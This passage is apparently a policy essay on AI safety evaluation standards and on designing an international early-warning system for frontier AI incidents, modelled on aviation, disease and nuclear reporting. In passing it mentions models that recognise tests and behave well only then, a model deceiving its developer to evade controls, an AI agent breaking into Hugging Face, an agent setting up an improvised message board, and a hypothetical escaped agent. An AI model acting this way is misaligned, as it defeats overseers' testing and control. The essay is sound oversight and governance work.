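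The European code calls for evaluations that are internally valid (accurate for the test itself), externally valid (a good guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducible (others get consistent results under the same conditions). A model that recognises tests may behave well every time, so its results can be reproducible without being externally valid. Casper and Mindermann report that this kind of behaviour, which resists oversight, is now a major practical problem for safety testing. Developers also increasingly use AI to run their safety tests, so people may struggle to verify the testing AI as well as the model being tested.

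Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing frontier AI risk into three types. In the first, scientists don't yet agree on a method. In the second, new practices conflict with established risk management. For example, a conventional assessment starts by stating a product's purpose and intended users, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and what it can do changes with its instructions and tools. In the third, experts agree on what to do, but companies do it badly or not at all.

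Only the last type is really ready for a standard, but it is a sizeable category. The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. It also describes the science of keeping child sexual abuse material out of AI systems as fairly mature, but says standardisation and adoption lag behind. The measurement problem is a good reason not to certify a model as safe overall, but it does not justify leaving a sandbox poorly secured.

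### Flexible rules and detailed ones

The European code mostly sets goals and leaves the means to the developer. It repeatedly calls for measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art", and it encourages new methods that achieve equal or better safety. This suits a fast-moving field, because a hacking benchmark written into a rule in 2025 would probably be easy for current models to pass.

This flexibility makes enforcement harder. To show that a developer's measures were inappropriate, the AI Office would have to argue about the state of the science with a company that knows its own models much better. Compliance with a deadline or a ban on internet access is far easier to check. Detailed rules can also protect outsiders. If a company offers an evaluator three days for testing, the evaluator can point to the code's 20 business days, though companies may come to treat that figure as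 a maximum.

The code's section on computer security combines the two approaches. It pairs each goal with a specific measure, such as encrypting a model's weights during transport. A developer may use a different measure, which leaves room for better ideas, but it must explain to the AI Office why the alternative works equally well. The same method seems well suited to containment. Isolation from the internet could be the default, and a developer that wanted to test a model online would have to justify it in writing beforehand.

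For risks that nobody can yet measure well, a disclosure rule would do more good than a numerical limit. It could require developers to state how many attempts they gave a model in each test, with which tools and for how long, so that another team could repeat the test. The code already requires much of this in reports to the AI Office, but not in the public summaries. Publishing it more widely, without the details most useful to attackers, would give scientists in other countries the comparisons they need to develop better measurements.

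The EU could also test rules in its code before ISO and the IEC consider them as international standards. The EU can revise its code relatively quickly, but other governments had no vote on it and may see it as a European rule. ISO and the IEC are slow, but the United States and China both vote in their AI subcommittee. If a containment rule had worked in Europe for a year or two, the subcommittee would have a tested draft to start from.

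## How an international early-warning system could work: lessons from aviation, disease and nuclear accidents

The EU code requires a developer to review its safety procedures after a near miss, but it does not require anyone to warn other developers. An international early-warning system would fill that gap. Aviation, public health and nuclear power have had such systems for decades, and it is as useful to study where they failed as where they succeeded.

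### Aviation: a receiver that cannot punish

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its pilots and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

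The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. It soon decided that people would report more freely to an agency with no power over their licences, so NASA has received the reports since 1976 through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA (2016), the FAA funds the system, but NASA pays for the director so that the system stays independent.

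NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* set out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes what happened. Their name and address go on a separate strip of the form.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached, because the programme doesn't cover those.
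3. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more detail. NASA then returns the strip as proof of the report, removes anything that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original.
5. Reports that analysts have studied in depth go into a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported it to NASA within ten days. This immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

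By the end of 2023 NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. NASA cannot order repairs, and many of those that result from its alerts are minor. For example, after a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge.

The collision of an Army helicopter and a passenger jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people, showed the weakness of a system that can only warn. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which Homendy chairs. In under five years, pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport through one airline programme, and NASA's system and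 several others held more reports. Radar data showed that helicopters on two routes had come within 500 feet of an aeroplane 348 times since 2018. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport had proposed moving or closing the relevant part of one route, but the FAA did neither.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on such recommendations as part of the probable cause, and poor data sharing as a contributing factor. Many helicopter operators didn't know that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in passenger jets. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. It could have taken this simple precaution years earlier, but nobody was responsible for telling the operators.

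Some people also withheld information out of fear. Homendy describes an FAA safety specialist who would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. The specialist said that staff had not reported events they were required to. Controllers filed about 40 reports a year about the airport through their own confidential reporting programme, but the pilots in the helicopter's brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash.

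### Disease: what happens when a state stays silent

A pilot can report a mistake without asking anyone's permission, but reports of disease outbreaks usually come from governments, which may lose trade and tourism by disclosing them. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among almost all countries, are meant to make it harder for governments to stay silent about outbreaks.

Each country must keep a contact point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any time. When an unusual outbreak occurs, national officials consider whether it is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two of these apply, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. If they have too little information to decide, they should consult WHO.

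WHO can also act on information from other sources, such as press reports, laboratories or a neighbouring government. It must then ask the country concerned to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information it has. If the country turns down WHO's offer to help assess the outbreak, and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out this change from "may" to "should", which took effect for most countries in September 2025.

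The rules give governments some protection in return. WHO generally doesn't share a country's notification with other countries until it has a particular reason to, such as confirmed spread across borders or the country's inability to contain the outbreak. This makes notifying WHO less risky for the government, but it can delay the warning to everyone else.

Using other sources partly worked at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority, and a disease-tracking service also picked up the story. WHO asked China for verification the next day, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January. WHO had learned of the outbreak without a formal notification, but it did not get a full answer by the deadline.

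The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in late 2013 was a clearer failure. According to the encyclopaedia article *International Health Regulations*, seven major reviews named poor compliance with the regulations as a major reason for the slow response. They also agreed that countries could not reliably assess their own readiness. A duty to report within 24 hours does little good if a country lacks the laboratories and staff to recognise an outbreak.

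### Nuclear accidents: a duty with a high threshold

After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government waited more than two days to announce the accident. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a convention on early notification that September, and it came into force a month later, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

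The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country that has an accident to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any country that may be affected "forthwith" what happened, when and where. The country must then promptly send the details they need to protect people, including the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather forecast and the results of monitoring. The IAEA passes the warning on, and every country must have a contact point available around the clock.

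The convention sets no deadline in hours and gives the IAEA no power to inspect a suspected site. A country may provide the details in confidence. Most importantly, the duty to report applies only if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another country. Countries may report smaller accidents but don't have to.

A radioactive release in 2011 showed what the IAEA could achieve when governments cooperated. On 11 November Czech authorities told the agency that they had found traces of radioactive iodine in the air, and it contacted other countries in the region, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Mysterious I-131 release traced to Hungarian firm*. Hungary's regulator then identified the probable source as an institute in Budapest that made radioactive materials for hospitals. The release was harmless, as the IAEA calculated that breathing the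 air for a year would have given a person about 0.01 microsieverts, compared with an average background dose of 2,400. But the institute had been releasing iodine since 8 September, about two months before anyone raised the alarm.

The same method failed in 2017. Most European countries detected radioactive ruthenium that autumn, at levels that *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* calls considerable but innocuous. Every country that had sent measurements to the IAEA denied having an accident that could explain them. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency could not locate the source unless a country reported what had happened. French scientists put the measurements into a model of how particles travel through the air and traced the release to the Volga and Ural regions of Russia, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive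 plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*. No country or institution accepted responsibility, and Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex, denied it.

Because the ruthenium was harmless by the time it reached other countries, the country responsible could argue that it had no duty to report. A high reporting threshold spares governments many trivial notices, but it also lets them keep quiet about accidents that other operators could learn from, and an international warning system for AI would have the same problem.

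### What AI developers must report

AI has no equivalent international system. California and the European Union require some reports to officials, and two public collections gather accounts of incidents from around the world.

| | Who reports what? | To whom? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police |
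| EU AI Act: the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers report serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay. The EU code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers report serious incidents, once the rules for these systems apply | Authorities in the country where the incident happened | Usually within 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
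| OECD incident monitor | Nobody has to report, and software collects press articles | The public | No deadline |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit an account of harm | Editors, who review and publish it | No deadline |

The legal duties to report mostly begin when someone has been harmed. Under California's SB 53, a critical safety incident includes a death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and it applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so whether OpenAI had to report it to California would probably depend on that category.

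The EU code is clearer on this point. It gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, but the five days begin only when the developer knows that its model was involved. This deadline would not have made OpenAI's announcement in July any earlier, because the main delay was in noticing the attack. A report from someone outside the company is often the best way to shorten that delay.

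Neither law requires officials to warn other developers. California's emergency office can pass reports to the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly anonymised summary. That may help legislators, but a developer whose model has the same fault as a reported one needs to know much sooner.

The public collections, by contrast, share information widely but receive little that is secret. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but was limited to tangible harms from AI systems already in use. It did not track near misses or vulnerabilities. The OECD published a common reporting format in 2025 that would help countries compare incidents, but it is voluntary and does not set up a body to receive reports, check them or send out warnings.

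### Reporting between developers and governments

Kolt and colleagues propose a more complete system, in which developers would report three kinds of information. Only governments would receive details of how developers train and use their models, including upcoming training runs. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and harms, including test results, incidents, near misses and signs of dangerous abilities. They would also learn what safeguards the developer used and where those had failed.

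This division protects trade secrets. If a model helped someone attack a computer network, competitors would learn what the model had done but not how the developer had built or trained it. Some reports to competitors would omit the developer's name, while trusted government bodies would see the full version.

To get these reports, a developer would have to contribute its own. Kolt and colleagues call this reciprocity. It gives companies a reason to join and prevents them from benefiting without sharing anything. Under a voluntary system, developers might also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith. Under a compulsory one, the law could protect them from liability arising from what they reported and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, which independent auditors could help detect.

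The most difficult objection, which Kolt and colleagues raise themselves, is that a duty to disclose test results may discourage testing, because a company that never looks for a dangerous ability has nothing to report. Reporting duties therefore work best alongside a duty to run certain tests, such as those in the EU code.

Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors also worked, and the design reflects developers' concerns but includes much less about people outside those companies. Hugging Face detected the July attack but might not have qualified as a participating frontier developer, and a hospital under attack would not. Reciprocity makes sense for sharing detailed lessons about safeguards, but an urgent warning should reach anyone in danger.

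Making reports anonymous is also harder than in aviation, where a pilot is one of hundreds of thousands. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that competitors could often guess which company had filed a report from the tests it described. They also leave open when developers should report and how quickly.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Accepting reports from everyone would bring in more information, but it could also make the important warnings harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early-warning system receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 describe real dangers. Its analysts flag 90% of the real dangers and wrongly flag 5% of the other reports.

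The analysts catch 90 real dangers, but they also send false alerts for 5% of the other 9,900 reports, or 495. Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are true. Most alerts are wrong even though the analysts are fairly accurate, because real dangers are rare among the reports.

Now suppose the system accepts only 1,000 reports, all from people it has reason to trust, and these contain the same 100 dangers. The analysts still catch 90 but send only 45 false alerts, so 67% of alerts are true. But if the trusted reporters see only 60 of the dangers, the analysts catch 54.

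| | Reports | Real dangers | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports | 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Trusted reporters see every danger | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Trusted reporters see 60 dangers | 1,000 | 60 | 54 | 47 | 53% |

Air traffic controllers already face a false-alarm rate similar to the open system's. Homendy cites research estimating that 81–87% of controllers' collision alerts are nuisance alerts, and suggesting that so many may slow their response to the critical ones. On the night of the Washington crash, recordings captured the alert in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in half an hour. A minister or security chief who received five false warnings about AI for every true one would probably start ignoring them.

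But closing the open channel would lose its 9,000 reports, which include 40 dangers that trusted reporters never saw. A better solution is to keep the channel open and check its reports twice before sending an alert. In the example, a first check flags 36 of the 40 dangers, along with 448 false reports. If a different team then checks these 484 with the same accuracy, about 32 real dangers and 22 false reports remain. Together, the two channels would catch 86 of the 100 dangers, and 55% of all alerts would be true.

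Using a second team adds 484 checks and some delay. That team must use different evidence or methods, because two teams with the same blind spot will make the same mistakes. The open reporting channel will get worse if people use AI to write worthless reports, as the maintainers of curl found. If there were 30,000 reports and still only 100 real dangers, less than 6% of the alerts from a single check would be true.

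### Who would report, and to whom

A trusted reporter is a person or body whose reports get priority in an early-warning system because of the reporter's position, competence and record. European law already has a comparable status for organisations that report illegal content to online platforms. National officials grant the status to applicants that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms and work accurately, and they can revoke it.

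An AI system could not require independence from developers, since their staff often see a danger first. It could accept four groups:

- safety and security staff whom each frontier developer nominates, who would have a duty to report
- embedded evaluators and national testing institutes
- cybersecurity agencies and companies that detect attacks, including platforms such as Hugging Face
- individual employees whose jobs give them direct knowledge, reporting in confidence and without their employer's permission.

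Organisations would apply for trusted status and renew it every two years. The main test of their record should be whether they gave evidence that others could check. If the system counted only how often their warnings proved true, they would learn to hold back ambiguous early signs. They should lose the status for inventing or concealing evidence, but not for an honest mistake. Everyone else could use the open channel, and people who repeatedly sent good reports through it could apply for trusted status.

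Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that government recipients need: secure handling of information, technical competence, the capacity to respond, and independence. Experience in aviation suggests separating the capacity to respond from the other three. The receiver should be a small technical body that cannot fine developers or license their models, so that people can report to it without handing evidence directly to a regulator. Several governments would pay for it through a common fund, and its director would serve a fixed term.

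AI could have national receivers instead of a single global office. NASA's briefing lists confidential reporting systems for aviation in more than a dozen countries, including Britain since 1982 and China since 2004. The AI receivers could use a common form, and a small international centre could connect them. Reporters who did not trust their own government could go directly to the centre.

### From report to alert

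Once a report arrived, the centre would handle it in these steps:

1. **Sort:** Two analysts read each trusted report within a day and remove the reporter's name before anyone else sees it. They judge how severe the danger could be and how strong the evidence is. Open reports wait longer and go through the two checks described above.
2. **Trace:** If an unknown agent has attacked someone, the centre sends technical traces of the attack to every participating developer. Each must search its own logs and reply within 24 hours, as countries must reply to WHO.
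3. **Check:** A national institute or another qualified team tries to reproduce the problem, or examines the logs if reproducing it would be dangerous.
4. **Alert:** The centre warns possible victims, developers with similar models, and national cybersecurity agencies. Each alert states how severe the danger is and whether anyone has confirmed it. If waiting could cost lives, the centre sends an unconfirmed warning and labels it as such.
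5. **Follow up:** Recipients who could fix the problem have 14 days to tell the centre what they have done or why they have done nothing. The centre asks again if the answer is inadequate.
6. **Publish:** Every month the centre publishes the number of reports, alerts and responses, with short accounts of the lessons. Fuller accounts follow once developers have fixed the problem, or after 90 days unless publication would still help attackers.

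Grading the alerts addresses a fault Homendy identified in the controllers' system, where every alert looked the same however serious the conflict. The follow-up step addresses the more important failure in Washington, where officials did not act on the many warnings they had. The centre could not force anyone to act, but it could publish a list of unanswered alerts. Regulators could then use their existing powers, which Bommasani and colleagues suggest could deal with many of the risks such reports reveal.

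The system would also collect near misses that mean little on their own. In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw an agent set up an improvised message board, which might have seemed a curiosity. If three developers had reported similar behaviour in the same month, the centre could have told all of them to look for it before restarting their tests.

### Secrecy and retaliation

Developers and governments will both want to keep reports confidential. The nuclear convention allows this, which can make information about an accident hard to verify. When the campaign group WISE tried to verify two published documents about the ruthenium release of 2017, the IAEA would neither confirm nor deny that they were genuine, and the Dutch nuclear regulator refused access because releasing them could cause international tension. The AI centre's rules should therefore put a time limit on confidentiality. A developer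 could ask for an extension but would have to give a specific reason, and the centre would publish how many extensions it had granted to each company.

Even with a deadline, developers could send reports too vague to learn from. The centre could reject an empty report, but it would often struggle to tell whether a plausible one left out something important. Embedded evaluators could help by comparing some reports with the developer's records, if their agreements allowed it.

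Removing an employee's name offers limited protection if only five people knew about the problem. The centre would have to ask employees who report problems which details could identify them, and sometimes wait to share the information until it could attribute it to another source. Employees would still need legal protection against retaliation, which laws such as SB 53 could extend to reports made to the centre. The FAA's experience suggests that people may remain afraid to report even where a confidential system has worked for decades, so the centre should also regularly survey employees about whether they feel able to do so.

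Developers also need an incentive to report near misses, but they should not get the same immunity as pilots. A pilot who briefly drifts off course has usually made an honest mistake, whereas a company that runs a dangerous test without adequate monitoring has often made a decision, possibly to save money. Regulators could waive fines for near misses reported within ten days if nobody was harmed and the developer had neither acted recklessly nor let the same fault recur. Victims should remain free to sue, so that a company cannot escape responsibility for a serious attack by reporting it.

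### False alarms and misuse of reports

A false alert can do harm. A hospital might disconnect its systems unnecessarily, or a developer might lose customers over a fault its model didn't have. Competitors and hostile governments could also submit false reports deliberately. Prioritising trusted reporters and repeating checks would reduce these risks, and the centre should correct its mistakes as publicly as it made them. It should still tolerate more false alarms about a possible mass-casualty attack than about a minor fault, because failing to warn of an attack would do far more harm.

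The centre's files would be valuable to criminals and spies. NASA can limit this danger by destroying the original reports, but AI researchers may need detailed logs for months to reproduce a problem. The centre could delete names quickly and leave the most sensitive technical evidence with the national institute doing the check, so that a thief could not steal everything at once. Most recipients would need to know how to protect themselves, and only the developers concerned would need the exact method of attack.

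Governments could also misuse reports. An intelligence agency that learned of a weakness in a foreign company's model might prefer to exploit it. Members could promise to use reports only for defence, but nobody could reliably verify that promise. Notifying the affected developer at the same time as any government would be safer, because an agency could not then quietly delay the repair.

### States that will not share

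Countries hide accidents that they expect to be costly or embarrassing, and those with leading AI developers also have military and commercial secrets to protect. The best precedent for dealing with this is WHO's ability to use sources other than the country's own government. The AI centre would accept reports about a country from foreign victims, researchers and security companies, ask that country for an explanation, and warn other countries if none came within 24 hours.

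Detecting and tracing AI incidents from outside would work less well than it does for radiation. Ruthenium in the air is unmistakable, and scientists can work out roughly where it came from even if every government denies responsibility. An attack by an AI agent can look like the work of human hackers, and the agent can route it through computers in several countries. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had broken in but not whose it was. A developer that ignored a request to search its logs might never be identified, and an accident inside a laboratory would leave no outside trace.

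Either the United States or China could decline to join. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations and left WHO in January 2026. China has accepted similar duties for disease and nuclear accidents, but the delay in January 2020 shows that a country can accept such a duty and still answer late.

Companies could join the system even if their governments did not, as long as national law allowed them to share the information. A global developer would want warnings about attacks on its customers. Even if the two governments rejected everything else, they might accept a direct line for the gravest emergencies, with no inspections or public reports. Such a line would do little to help engineers learn from one another's mistakes, but it could give another country a few hours to disconnect its hospitals or power stations before an escaped AI agent reached them.
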